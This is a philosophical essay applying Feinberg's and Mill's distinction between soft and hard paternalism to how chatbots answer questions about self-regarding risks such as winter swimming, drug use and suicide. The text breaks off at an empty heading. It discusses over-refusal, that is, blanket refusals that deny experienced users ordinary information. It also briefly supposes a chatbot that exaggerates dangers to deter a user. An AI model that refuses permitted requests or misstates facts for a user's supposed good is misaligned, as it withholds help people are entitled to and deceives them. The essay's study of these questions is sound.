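# Soft and hard paternalism in AI responses to self-regarding risk

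## Self-regarding risk and the two kinds of paternalism

Paternalism is, roughly, interference with people for their own good. Philosophers divide it into a soft kind, which protects people from dangerous choices that are not really their own, and a hard kind, which protects them even from choices that are their own. The debate developed around laws on drugs, helmets and seat belts, and around doctors who decide what is best for a patient. It now also applies to AI systems, because people ask chatbots for help with things that could injure or kill them.

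Suppose two people ask the same chatbot how long an adult can swim in near-freezing water before their arms stop working. One has swum through fifteen winters and plans to cross a lake with a friend alongside in a boat. The other lives near the lake, has had a terrible month, and has begun to think about suicide. A full answer helps the first person plan the swim but may help the second end their life. Refusing to answer might protect the second person, but it treats the first as unfit to be trusted with facts about a sport they know well.

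The swimmer's message and the distressed person's may differ by only a word or two, and those words may mislead. The swimmer has no reason to mention the boat in a one-line question. The person in distress may leave the distress out, from shame or because they expect a refusal, and can easily claim to be a swimmer. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, remarks that onlookers very often do not know how voluntary behavior is. A chatbot may have only one line of text to go on, without the face and voice that onlookers can usually see and hear.

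### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Both people are considering a self-regarding risk, meaning a risk of harm wholly or mainly to the person who takes it. The harm may be an unwanted possibility, as it is for the swimmer, or the purpose of the act. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished these cases in *Social Philosophy*. Someone who knowingly swallows arsenic causes the harm directly, while someone who smokes or drives too fast only makes it more likely. Feinberg later wrote *Harm to Self* (1986), the most influential modern treatment of paternalism.

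The idea of a self-regarding part of life is older. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued for "perfect freedom, legal and social" wherever an adult's conduct affects nobody else's interests, or affects only people who are willing. Mill also stated the objection that hardly anyone can do themselves serious or lasting harm without some of it reaching the people close to them. If the swimmer drowns, two children may lose a parent, and the search crew will be at risk too.

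Mill accepted this and drew the line by duties instead of effects. Conduct stops being self-regarding once it breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to somebody else. A man who squanders the money his children need wrongs them by failing to provide for them, and he would be just as guilty if he had put the same money into a prudent investment. Mill thought nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. He also thought society should accept the vaguer loss it suffers when people neglect themselves, for the sake of freedom.

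This works better for debts than for grief. A suicide can harm a family far more than an unpaid bill harms a creditor, but it is hard to say which obligation it breaks. Mill allowed only that a man whose bad habits grieve his family deserves reproach for unkindness, which does not justify stopping him. Feinberg was more cautious and wanted the law to presume, until someone shows otherwise, that a desire to commit suicide is harmful to others as well as nonvoluntary. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, Feinberg (1983) compared the individual to a sovereign state with final authority over its own territory, but admitted that the borders of this personal territory are "entirely obscure and controversial." Grill calls the problem of marking them "largely an unsolved puzzle."

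The definition includes the word "mainly" because self-regarding risk is a matter of degree. Any part of the risk that falls on other people is a separate, non-paternalistic reason for caution. Grill's example is the ban on drunk driving, which protects drunk drivers and everyone else on the road. If a chatbot's designers have it refuse the swimmer's question to protect the rescue crew, they are not being paternalistic, though one may ask whether they show the same concern when someone wants advice on taking a small boat out in bad weather.

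### The man on the bridge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets three conditions for paternalism: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because it believes the interference will promote the person's welfare, interests, values or good. Pope (2004), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, a legal study of the concept, defines it more narrowly as restricting someone's self-regarding conduct, but requires only that the person's good be the primary reason.

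Paternalism here means overriding or replacing a person's own judgment about their own affairs for their own good. This covers more than restricting conduct. Grill mentions doctors who give a blood transfusion to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids it. The doctors decide in the patient's place, though they don't block anything the patient is trying to do. A benevolent lie can also be paternalistic, because it can leave every option open while distorting the person's judgment about which to choose. Honest argument is not paternalistic in this sense. Mill was content for people to press even unwelcome advice on one another, provided that the person advised remains "the final judge."

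The stock example that separates soft from hard paternalism also comes from *On Liberty*. Mill imagines someone about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. A public officer, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because Mill thinks liberty is doing what one wants, and this man is mistaken about what he is doing and does not want to end up in the water. But if harm is only a danger and not a certainty, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him but not hold him back by force. Mill made exceptions for a child, for someone delirious, and for anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

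Mill's rule about warning is thus a rule about risk. He does not say in this passage what the officer should do with a man who has heard the warning and wants to fall. Feinberg answers that, for all the officer knows, the man does want to fall, or to take the risk for some other purpose, and if he still wishes to proceed after a full warning, that is his business alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that the soft paternalist would let even a suicidal man go on, once it is clear that he knows about the bridge. This reading passed into the later debate. It is a reasonable extension of Mill's principle, but it moves from people who accept a danger to people who seek death, and that difference matters a great deal for the second person at the lake.

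Soft paternalism protects a person from a self-regarding choice only because the choice is not voluntary enough, or while someone finds out whether it is. How voluntary a choice is depends on things like the person's knowledge, their state of mind and the pressure they are under. Feinberg thought that a choice made in ignorance or delirium is as alien to the person as one made by somebody else, so stopping it is rather like protecting them from an outsider. Hard paternalism protects a competent adult even from a self-regarding choice that is voluntary enough. A hard paternalist may keep hold of the man on the bridge even after he has understood the warning and asked to be let go.

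The clause about finding out matters because whoever might interfere usually doesn't know, in the first seconds of an encounter, whether the choice is sufficiently voluntary. Grill's glossary ties hard paternalism to choices *known* to be sufficiently voluntary and soft paternalism to choices *known* not to be, and adds that some writers also count interference meant to settle the matter as soft. The officer cannot tell what the man has heard about the bridge, and the chatbot cannot tell from either question about the cold lake whether the person's choice is sufficiently voluntary.

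Mill applied the same reasoning to the sale of poisons, where the seller's position is closer to a chatbot's than the officer's is. He thought the law could require a warning label without violating anyone's liberty, since no buyer could wish to be ignorant of the danger. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poisons always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. He added that people who are free to do something at their own risk must also be free to seek and receive advice about it. He was unsure only about advisers who make a living by promoting what society regards as an evil.

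### From the criminal law to a chatbot

Feinberg was writing about the state. His early essay on the topic asks when coercion by law is justified, and *Harm to Self* belongs to a four-volume work on the moral limits of the criminal law. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, a sustained criticism of Feinberg, Arneson shows that Feinberg rejected hard paternalism only as a reason for making something a crime. Feinberg was willing to let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and as far as Arneson can see, he never took a position on whether a private individual may act on paternalistic reasons. Arneson imagines exaggerating the dangers of smoking to a friend so that she will not take it up. A chatbot that overstated the dangers of cold water to put the swimmer off would be doing much the same thing, and Feinberg's theory of the criminal law does not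 settle whether that is wrong.

Applying his test to an AI system therefore extends it, and the extension needs an argument. Feinberg's reason for his view supports the extension, because the idea that a person's life belongs to that person and to no one else is not specific to legislators. Arneson points out that such a right of personal sovereignty, if it exists, also constrains private conduct, and would forbid someone to restrain a brother who had voluntarily chosen to jump from a roof. Mill's bridge example also supports the extension, since he lets anyone stop the man, not only an officer.

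Other parts of the case apply less well to chatbots. Feinberg objected to outright bans on risky pleasures partly because they create "serious risks of governmental tyranny," but a chatbot that declines to answer cannot fine or imprison anyone, and the person can look elsewhere. A widely used chatbot does resemble the law in how many people its rules affect. Grill notes that legal paternalism normally applies to large numbers of people at once, regardless of their individual preferences and circumstances, so the state may limit everyone's liberty to protect some. Similarly, a company that sets one rule for every question about cold water limits the help experienced swimmers can get in order to protect other users.

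### Soft, weak and libertarian

Other writers use these labels differently. Feinberg's early essay used "weak" and "strong" paternalism where he later wrote "soft" and "hard," and Pope treats the two pairs as synonyms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as different distinctions. It defines a weak paternalist as someone who interferes only with badly chosen means, for example by making people wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience. A strong paternalist also interferes with ends, for example by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if they really do prefer the wind in their hair. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* also treats the pairs as separate. Begon's survey of the field, *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, reports that some philosophers use "soft" and "hard" for something very close to this contrast between means and ends. Grill warns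 that economists often say "soft" when they mean that the interference is mild.

The economists' usage is the most likely to mislead when applied to AI, because so much of what a chatbot can do to people is mild. In Feinberg's sense, whether an interference is soft does not depend on its force. The officer is a soft paternalist even if he drags the unwary man off the bridge by his collar, while gently overriding a well-informed adult's considered decision counts as hard paternalism.

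"Libertarian paternalism" can fall under either kind. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term for arranging choices so that people are more likely to pick what is good for them by their own judgment, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. A crisis-line number placed above the answer to the question about the lake could be a nudge of this kind. Grill thinks that such measures are not paternalism in the normal sense if they do not interfere.

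Here, "soft" and "hard" always have Feinberg's later meaning. Consistency matters in practice because, as Pope argues, a writer who blurs the terms may endorse a hard policy as soft or dismiss a soft one as hard.

### Three positions and what divides them

Soft paternalism holds that others may protect adults only from self-regarding choices that are not voluntary enough, and may briefly delay them to check. Feinberg preferred to call this soft *anti*paternalism because he thought only the hard kind should be called paternalism. Hard paternalism holds that it is sometimes right to protect competent adults from voluntary choices too. Hard antipaternalism holds that others must leave a competent, uncoerced adult's self-regarding choice alone, without further tests of its quality. That definition follows Arneson. Begon uses the same name for a more extreme view, accepted by few philosophers,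 that forbids interference even with coerced choices.

Under Arneson's definition, a hard antipaternalist may shout to the man on the bridge but has no obvious justification for grabbing him, because he is acting from ignorance, not under coercion. In the lake case, a hard antipaternalist would answer both people unless the second is too unwell to be competent. A soft paternalist would want to know more about the second person before answering, and a hard paternalist might withhold the answer whatever they learned.

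Part of the disagreement is about what counts as paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and leaves open whether she limits his liberty or autonomy. It is similarly unclear whether a chatbot that withholds an answer limits the user's liberty or autonomy.

People who agree on that may still disagree about how much voluntariness is enough. Almost no choice is perfectly informed and calm, so someone has to set a threshold. Grill observes that where it is set matters greatly because most people accept soft paternalism and reject hard paternalism. Begon warns that whoever sets it may build in an existing mistrust of certain groups, or of people inclined to certain choices. A hard paternalist could also appear to be a soft one by setting the threshold high enough.

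Even a perfect standard is useless to someone who cannot tell whether a given person meets it. Mill thought that people who interfere are usually in this position. They rely on general presumptions, which may be quite wrong and which, even when right, "are as likely as not to be misapplied to individual cases" by people who see those cases only from outside. He wrote that the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. This is a strong reason to take the experienced swimmer's word, but a weaker reason to take the word of a person in distress, whose judgment of their own circumstances may have failed.

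## Feinberg's test: was the choice voluntary enough?

Mill's argument that people know their own affairs best supports their freedom only as far as they do know best. Feinberg wanted a defense of freedom that would hold even for someone about to make a mistake, because he believed the right to decide does not depend on deciding well. He thought Mill had shown that interference always harms people in some way and usually defeats its own purpose, but not that it does more harm than good in every case. Anyone who values freedom only because it makes people better off must therefore accept interference whenever freedom clearly won't do so.

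### A person as a sovereign state

Feinberg models an adult's authority over their own life on the sovereignty of states in international law. A sovereign state such as Peru governs itself by right, whereas Britain may grant Scotland some powers and later take them back. On this view, adults also have their authority by right, so it doesn't depend on other people granting it or on using it sensibly.

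Sovereignty of this kind doesn't come in degrees. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty just as surely as jet fighters over its capital do, although the jets are more serious. Feinberg concluded that nobody can defend a seat-belt law by calling it too small a violation to count. A liberal who wants such laws would do better to argue that personal sovereignty covers only major life decisions.

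In support, he asked readers to imagine being the person whom others want to stop. If they have a fact wrong, they would welcome the correction. If they chose the harmful option because it was harmful, that would be so irrational that it casts doubt on whether the choice was voluntary. The remaining cases involve disagreements about what is worth having, sacrifices for other people or for a cause, and a preference for pleasure now over comfort later. Few people would want anyone to overrule them on those. Some will regret the choice, but a person can regret a decision without wishing someone had forcibly prevented it. Arneson applies this to young adults who take up smoking although they know that older people tend to regret having started. A soft paternalist can't ban cigarettes on behalf of their older selves, because only the quality of the choice they make now counts.

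The same exercise explains why Feinberg could make an exception for nonvoluntary choices without giving up sovereignty. Someone who shakes arsenic over their scrambled eggs, thinking it is salt, has not decided to eat arsenic, so a person who knocks the fork away does not overrule any such decision. The best case for soft paternalism is that respect for people's decisions forbids others to override a real one, but also gives them a reason to step in when someone is about to suffer a harm they never chose.

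Both halves of Feinberg's argument have critics. Stick (1988), in *Book Review*, a review of *Harm to Self* for lawyers, was not convinced by the comparison of personal autonomy with national sovereignty. Stick argued that the independence of states is a poor ideal because governments are notorious for evading moral and legal rules, and that people depend on one another far more than countries do. But Stick understood why Feinberg wanted the comparison. If autonomy is valuable because it is rational, as Kant held, then others may step in whenever somebody chooses irrationally, whereas national sovereignty protects even arbitrary choices. Feinberg's appeal to what readers would want for themselves doesn't need the comparison, and it is the better argument.

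Arneson objects that Feinberg exaggerates when he calls nonvoluntary choices alien to the people who make them. A man who decides on impulse to race his car along a foggy road may be acting entirely in character. He may like being that kind of person and stand by the decision even if it ends badly. His choice is careless, but it still seems to be his own. The word "alien" describes the arsenic case much better than this one, so it matters a great deal how far a choice falls short of being voluntary, and in what way.

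### When a risk is reasonable

Feinberg first developed his test in "Legal Paternalism" (1971), starting from three distinctions. One is between intending harm and risking it. A man who chops off his left hand because he can't stand the sight of it intends to lose the hand. Someone who only risks harm has another goal, and the choice may make sense given that goal.

He also distinguished reasonable from unreasonable risks, and caution isn't always reasonable. A heart patient may sensibly continue demanding work, accepting the chance of a sudden fatal attack, in the hope of achieving something important. It is unreasonable to drive at sixty miles an hour through a twenty-mile zone to get to a party on time, but it may be reasonable to drive at fifty when one's wife is in labor. It is foolish to fight an armed robber over a wallet, but it may be reasonable to lunge at him to save one's life.

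To compare such cases, Feinberg borrowed five considerations from a 1915 article on negligence by the legal scholar Henry Terry:

- how likely the harm is
- how serious it would be
- how likely the risk is to achieve the person's goal
- how much that goal is worth to the person
- whether there is a less risky way to reach it

A risk is less reasonable to take when the harm is more likely or more serious. It is more reasonable when the goal is more valuable or more likely to be achieved, and when there are fewer safer ways to reach it.

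Outsiders can estimate most of this. A doctor may know the dangers of cold water better than the winter swimmer does, and anyone can ask whether there is a shorter route across the lake. But how much the crossing is worth depends on the swimmer's preferences, and onlookers tend to substitute their own. Someone who hates cold water sees no value in the crossing, so almost any risk looks foolish to them.

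For this reason Feinberg would not let the state stop an activity merely because it is extremely risky. The risk must also be manifestly unreasonable on the points that outsiders can assess. Even that is not enough, because people sometimes take unreasonable risks quite voluntarily.

### Degrees of voluntariness

The remaining distinction is between fully voluntary choices and the rest. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and acts without pressure or compulsion. A defeater is anything that makes a choice less voluntary. Feinberg's early list includes neurotic compulsion, misinformation, excitement, impulsiveness, judgment clouded by alcohol, and immature or defective reasoning. Grill's *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons* (2010) summarizes the later list in *Harm to Self*, which also includes subtle manipulation and time pressure.

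At the bottom of the scale are movements that aren't choices at all, as when an explosion knocks someone over, and mistakes as complete as the one with the arsenic. Almost everything else people do falls in between. Feinberg would allow interference only if an act was both dangerous and well short of voluntary. He thought Mill's principle probably protects even a neurotic man who marries someone suited to his neurosis, though the marriage will make him very unhappy and end in divorce. A drunk may walk home along a safe street, however muddled his decision, because nothing about the walk is dangerous.

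Coercion is the defeater that Feinberg came closest to measuring. A gunman who demands a wallet leaves his victim able to refuse, but only at a terrible price. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a university handout on these chapters of *Harm to Self*, sets out the measure as a subtraction:

differential coercive pressure = cost of the threat − cost of the demand

The pressure a threat exerts depends on how bad the threatened harm is compared with the act demanded. It is enormous when someone need only pour a cup of coffee to escape death, and almost nil when they would have to betray their comrades to escape a mild harm. Where nobody else's interests are at stake, Feinberg judges both the harm and the act by the values of the person under threat. By that measure, the threat of a pat on the back coerces someone who is so terrified of pats that they will sign away most of their property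 to avoid one. Illness and poverty usually count as circumstances of a choice rather than as coercion, unless the other party wrongfully caused them.

According to the handout, Feinberg let the threshold for a valid consent vary with its purpose. In one of his cases, a mother agrees to become a millionaire's mistress so that he will pay for her child's surgery. Feinberg thought her consent voluntary enough to give the man a defense against a criminal charge, but not enough to let him sue her for breaking the agreement. (The handout's author thinks his treatment of the case looks dated.)

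According to Arneson, Feinberg's rule in *Harm to Self* is that the greater the harm or risk to oneself, and the more irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. A hasty choice may be voluntary enough for a bad haircut but not for an amputation.

A variant of Mill's bridge, which Grill devised as an objection to antipaternalism, also helps to explain why Feinberg needed a variable standard. A calm, intelligent woman who wants to live knows the general condition of the bridge but miscalculates and concludes that it will hold. Her mistake is small and her choice is otherwise about as voluntary as choices get, yet it will probably kill her. A fixed threshold low enough to avoid interfering with everyday choices would let her cross. If the threshold rises with the stakes, even a small mistake may justify stopping her, though critics suspect that this covertly reintroduces concern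 for her welfare.

### The presumption and the tribunal

Nobody can directly observe how voluntary a person's choice is. Feinberg wrote that, for all anyone knows, someone drunk or upset would do exactly the same thing sober and calm. But if an act is plainly self-damaging, and most calm and normal people would never do it, there are strong grounds, "if only of a statistical sort," for thinking they would not. He called this inference a presumption, and it allows that some competent adult might knowingly choose such an act. The unreasonableness of a risk is evidence about voluntariness because the more unreasonable the risk, the less likely a clear-headed person would be to take it.

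Feinberg would let a policeman, or anyone else, use force to stop a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The man would then get a hearing before an official tribunal. If it found him calm, competent and free, and he still wanted to go ahead, he could. Feinberg first put the burden of proof on the man, then wondered whether that was too much to ask, and accepted evidence from any source. The tribunal could hear opposing sides, as a court does, or investigate the facts itself. The stronger the presumption that the choice was not voluntary, the more elaborate the procedure and the stricter the standards of evidence should be.

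This rule about evidence sets how sure the tribunal must be that a choice was voluntary enough, and the required certainty rises with how rarely people in their right mind choose such a thing. It is easy to confuse with the variable standard, which sets how voluntary the choice must be and rises with the gravity of the harm. Smoking kills, for example, so the variable standard for choosing to smoke is high. But a great many ordinary people choose to smoke, so there is little reason to presume that any one smoker is not choosing freely.

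The tribunal must determine "whether the choice really is his," not whether it is wise. Grill points out that Feinberg can't let reasonableness decide the question, since the purpose of antipaternalism is to protect choices that are less than perfectly reasonable. In practice, the tribunal's members will find it hard to ignore whether the choice is wise, because the oddness of the act, which created the presumption, will also incline them to think that the man must be ill. He is protected because evidence about his state of mind can overturn the presumption. Once it has, they must let him go, however much they dislike the result.

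Feinberg's final formula lets the state prevent self-regarding harm only when the conduct falls well short of being voluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it does. On the second ground, officials may hold a man until they know whether his choice was voluntary enough. If it was, an afternoon in custody is a real loss to him. A soft paternalist can accept that loss because the detention helps settle the question and ends once it is settled.

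### Dr. Doe and Mr. Roe

Feinberg applied the test to three imaginary conversations. In each, Richard Roe asks Dr. Doe to prescribe drug X, and the doctor refuses because it will, or very probably will, damage Roe's health.

Suppose Roe replies that Dr. Doe is mistaken and the drug is harmless. Feinberg sides with Doe. Whether a drug is harmful is a technical question on which the state presumes that the layman is wrong, and if Roe takes a dangerous drug believing it is safe, he has not chosen to harm himself. In the bridge case, a full warning was enough to leave the man free to go on. Doe has warned Roe too, but Roe doesn't believe him, and Feinberg still lets the state protect Roe from his ignorance. It seems that a warning makes a choice voluntary only if the person believes it. This gives experts a great deal of power, which is tolerable only when they are right.

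Roe might instead say that he wants the harm, in which case he is not mistaken about the facts. But Feinberg held that the overwhelming majority of choices to injure oneself for the sake of the injury are not fully voluntary, so he presumes that Roe's isn't either. The next step is to look for signs of derangement, illness, severe depression or agitation. If there are none, and Roe can convince an objective panel that his choice is voluntary (an "unlikely event!" in Feinberg's view), the state must stop constraining him.

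Feinberg found the hardest case to be a Roe who admits the danger and accepts it for the pleasure. This Roe may be a thoughtful hedonist who prefers a short, intense life to a long, dull one. Feinberg would not trust any state with the power to declare a person's philosophy sick, because he thought it would inevitably misuse that power. But much depends on the drug. If X gives an hour of mild euphoria and then an immediate, violently painful death, taking it is so unreasonable that there is again a strong presumption that the choice is not voluntary. If X works like nicotine, and only decades of heavy use create a grave risk, taking it may be unreasonable, but many normal people take unreasonable risks of this kind. The state should constantly remind users of the medical facts, "with no softening of the gory details," but it may not ban the drug outright.

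Roe says the same thing in both versions about how much he values the pleasure. Only the likelihood, seriousness and timing of the harm differ, and a doctor knows more about these than the patient does. Feinberg can therefore reach opposite verdicts without claiming that Roe is wrong to value pleasure so highly.

### An AI in the doctor's place

Suppose Roe asks a chatbot how much of drug X to take. If he believes the drug is safe, the chatbot can do much of what Dr. Doe would do. It can explain the evidence and answer his objections for as long as he likes. If he knows the dangers and wants the pleasure anyway, and the drug is like nicotine, the chatbot can set out the risks without softening them and leave the decision to him, as Feinberg wanted the state to do for smokers.

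The test is harder to apply when Roe and the chatbot still disagree about the facts. In Feinberg's example the state backs the doctor, who has a license and has presumably met the patient. A chatbot's opinion has no such standing, and the user may well know more. Someone who has swum through fifteen winters has learned things about cold water and how their own body reacts to it that manuals don't cover. If they reject a warning, the chatbot has weaker grounds than Dr. Doe for treating the disagreement as ignorance.

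A chatbot also cannot examine anyone. Dr. Doe can take Roe's blood pressure, read his notes, smell the alcohol on his breath and ask the brother who came with him to wait outside. A chatbot that works through text has only what Roe types. This makes it harder to judge even the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, the considerations that outsiders judge best, because they depend on Roe's weight, his heart and whatever else he is taking. Defeaters are harder still to detect, since a person can be drunk, frightened or under someone else's control and still write an ordinary sentence. A model has ways to learn more, but it starts with the kind of statistical inference that Feinberg's policeman makes, and with less evidence, since the policeman can see the axe.

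The lack of a tribunal matters most when Roe wants the harm. Feinberg's presumption is rebuttable because Roe can make his case to a panel. A chatbot can't send him to one or receive its verdict, so he can only offer more text. If the chatbot accepts his assurance that he is calm and sane, the presumption protects nobody, because anyone can type those words. If it never accepts such assurances, even the rare person who could have convinced a panel has no way to rebut the presumption.

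When a person wants to be injured, refusing every time is probably the better policy. If Feinberg was right that almost none of these choices are fully voluntary, this policy will wrong very few people and may save many from an injury they did not really choose. But it goes beyond his test, under which the state could hold someone back only until it had determined whether the choice was voluntary enough. The case for always refusing gets weaker as the activity gets more ordinary. For winter swimming, it would mean refusing a great many people who know exactly what they are doing, in order to protect a few who don't.

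A doctor can also tell Roe to come back on Thursday. By then the alcohol will have worn off and the excitement may have passed, so the delay itself helps show whether his choice was voluntary enough. A chatbot may never hear from him again, in which case the delay becomes a refusal, and it can't take back an answer once given. Or Roe may open a new conversation, leave out the phrase that raised the concern, and get his answer a minute later. The only delay a chatbot can reliably impose is to ask a question before answering, such as who else will be at the lake. This takes Roe a few seconds, a far lighter burden than the detention Feinberg was prepared to allow, but it also reveals far less than a hearing would.

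If Roe convinced the panel that his choice was voluntary enough, the state would have to stop constraining him, but Dr. Doe would not necessarily have to prescribe the drug. In discussing control over one's own body, Feinberg gave people a right to the surgery they voluntarily choose only if the surgeon is willing. A doctor might have other reasons to refuse a voluntary request, and so might the people who design a chatbot.

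## The rival views: overriding voluntary choices, or never questioning them

Someone might refuse a voluntary request because granting it would be bad for the person who makes it. Feinberg would not let a criminal law rest on that reason, but hard paternalists would. They generally accept that adults manage most of their own affairs better than anyone else could, and that living under orders is itself bad for a person. Arneson counts autonomy as a key part of a good life, but he thinks that "a hard coercive shove away from the bad" can sometimes improve anyone's life. In *A New Normative Defense of Hard Paternalism*, Pope would allow such interference only when seven conditions all hold. He opens with a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who wanted people to try persuasion first, and to turn to stronger pressure or perhaps a law only when the risks were far out of proportion to the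 benefits.

Hard antipaternalists attack Feinberg from the other side, for letting anyone test a competent adult's choice at all.

### A person's own good as a reason

Arneson argues against an absolute right to be left alone by first observing that violations of the same right can differ greatly in how much they take from a person. A right against theft covers a person's house and also their spare shirt button. A right not to be killed covers even someone who has fallen from a tall building and has two seconds to live when a man at a window shoots them for target practice. Violations of the right against paternalism vary in the same way. A seat-belt rule takes away very little of a driver's control over their life, while a theocracy that dictates every important decision takes nearly all of it. This loss has to be weighed against the good the interference does for the same person, which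 may be enormous. Arneson concludes that one should interfere when the interference is slight enough and the good great enough, and that refusing ever to do so is "fanaticism."

Feinberg's comparison with sovereign states doesn't answer this, because Arneson can agree that even a stray fishing boat violates a border and still think some violations are justified. A better answer is that Feinberg's ban covers only the criminal law, and the threat of prison and public condemnation is seldom a slight interference. But that answer doesn't rule out milder interference, which is the only kind a chatbot is likely to practice.

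Feinberg also disputed the examples. Many people would accept a law that makes hikers wear bright red in hunting season, but Feinberg thought other reasons could justify it: some hikers would wear brown without thinking of the danger, the public might pay for their treatment, and a hunter who shot one of them would have to live with it. Arneson changes the example to remove these reasons. Every hiker knows the risk and takes it for the thrill, all of them have insurance, and the hunters are careful people who would feel no guilt. He still finds the law sensible because it stops people from getting shot. Arneson is right on this point, because a right without exceptions has to hold even in this imaginary case, though lawmakers can reasonably ignore it. His argument still leaves room for a weaker right that usually, but not always, outweighs a person's good. In *Liberalism and Paternalism*,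 Shafer-Landau (2005) reports a similar loss of confidence after once finding Feinberg's case convincing.

Feinberg held that antipaternalists must treat paternalistic reasons as "morally illegitimate or invalid." An outweighed reason still counts and could prevail in another case, but an invalid reason doesn't count at all. Grill asks how a person's good could ever fail to count. In one of Grill's cases, a woman is about to perform a dangerous stunt, entirely voluntarily. Stopping her would restrict her liberty, but it would also protect her health and remove a small risk to a passer-by who has not agreed to it. Suppose her liberty has a weight of 10, her health 3 and the passer-by's safety 8. The two reasons for stopping her total 11, which outweighs her liberty. If her health may not count, only the 8 remains, and others must let her go ahead.

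Grill finds this perverse, because the woman may agree that her health gives others some reason to stop her and disagree with them only about the passer-by. Discounting her health instead of ignoring it only sometimes helps. If her health counts for three-quarters of its weight, the total is 10.25 and they should stop her, but if it counts for half, the total is 9.5 and they shouldn't.

Feinberg could reply that the stunt should be stopped only if the risk to the passer-by is serious enough to justify that by itself. On Grill's method, a sturdier performer whose own health counted for only 1 could go ahead, though she would endanger the passer-by just as much. The frailer woman would be stopped because she is frail, which seems at least as hard to accept as the result Grill objects to.

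Feinberg's principle also applies to Tom, an example Arneson calls the Pouting Young Adult. Tom wants to die to express his disappointment at losing a job he wanted, a partner, or a rabbit that somebody else adopted first. He isn't ill or mistaken about anything, and he knows he would get over it. On Feinberg's view the law may not stop him, and Arneson thinks the same reasoning would forbid his friends to hold him back by force. Arneson thinks this result is badly wrong. In his view, people hold their lives somewhat as trustees do, with a duty to make something worthwhile of them for themselves or others. The duty weakens as the opportunity to fulfill it shrinks, so it doesn't bind someone who is dying slowly in pain that no drug can relieve.

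Feinberg discussed a similar case, accepted the conclusion, and called it the "litmus test for distinguishing the paternalist from the liberal." Arneson admires him for not pretending that such a choice could never be voluntary. In practice the conclusion would rarely apply. Almost nobody in a normal state of mind wants to die over a rabbit, so Feinberg would presume that Tom's choice was not voluntary and let others restrain him while they found out whether it was. Both philosophers would therefore advise restraining a real Tom, at least for the first few hours.

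### Mistakes that information does not cure

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly argues mainly from weaknesses that most people share. If a man is about to drink antifreeze that he takes for a sports drink and won't believe a warning, she would pull his arm away. She thinks it would be cruel to let him drink it out of respect for his decision. She argues that many everyday choices are like his. Psychologists and behavioral economists have found that people make predictable errors in reasoning, and that giving them the facts often doesn't correct these errors. Smokers have read the warnings and "sort of know" the danger, but they may not grasp how likely the illness is or imagine what living with it would be like. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults still smoked, and she would ban cigarettes outright.

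She wants people to reach their own goals, and Ben-Moshe quotes her as allowing interference only where the means they have chosen will defeat those goals. Since everyone shares these weaknesses, she doesn't think they justify one group ruling another. She would have an elected government protect its citizens from themselves, as it now protects them from each other.

Arneson adds an argument about fairness, and suspects that Feinberg's position is "an ideology of the good choosers." People differ in how well they choose, largely through luck in their genes and upbringing. Good choosers gain little from protective rules because they would have avoided the harm anyway, while poor choosers gain more and tend to be worse off already. Someone who thinks benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people therefore has a reason to favor hard paternalism.

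Feinberg would stop the man with the antifreeze too, since he is in the same position as someone who unknowingly salts their eggs with arsenic. Smokers are different because everybody has gaps in their knowledge like theirs. If a voluntary choice required a vivid grasp of every consequence, hardly anyone would ever have voluntarily chosen a career or a spouse. Feinberg required only that choices be voluntary *enough*, and Arneson agrees that a much higher standard would leave people little right to decide for themselves. The American smoking rate has also fallen well below 20 percent without a ban, which counts against Conly. The fairness argument is harder to answer because soft paternalism already protects poor choosers from some of their worst mistakes, as Arneson admits, but not from the bad decisions they make knowingly. Feinberg can only insist that those decisions belong to them as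 much as good choosers' decisions do.

A paternalist who appeals to people's own goals must also decide which goals are theirs. Ben-Moshe calls paternalism internal when it corrects a person by the standards of their own true or ideal self, and external when the standard comes from elsewhere, as when a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the religion mistaken. The true self consists of the values someone holds most deeply, and the ideal self consists of the values they would hold if they had more imagination or consistency. In his example, a riding accident has paralyzed Mr. R., aged forty-two, from the neck down. A few days later, with full decisional capacity, Mr. R. asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern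 who wants to keep the ventilator running can therefore say that she is holding him to his own values.

Ben-Moshe finds internal paternalism easiest to justify when the patient could also come to accept the correction by reasoning, rather than through a conversion or a blow to the head. If Mr. R. still wants to die after long discussion, the doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. With these limits, Ben-Moshe would count internal paternalism as soft, because it too protects people from choices that are not fully their own.

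This stretches the term, perhaps unnecessarily. Feinberg's list of defeaters includes strong emotion, and death is irreversible, so he could justify a delay for someone who asks to die days after a catastrophe. Once the patient has had time to reflect, Ben-Moshe says the doctors should give way, as Feinberg would. The idea is also hard to apply. Ben-Moshe wants doctors who know the patient well, or can consult someone who does, and who talk with the patient at length. He warns that they may mistake their own values for the patient's true self. A chatbot can talk at length, but it may have only just met the person.

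### The line between voluntary enough and not quite

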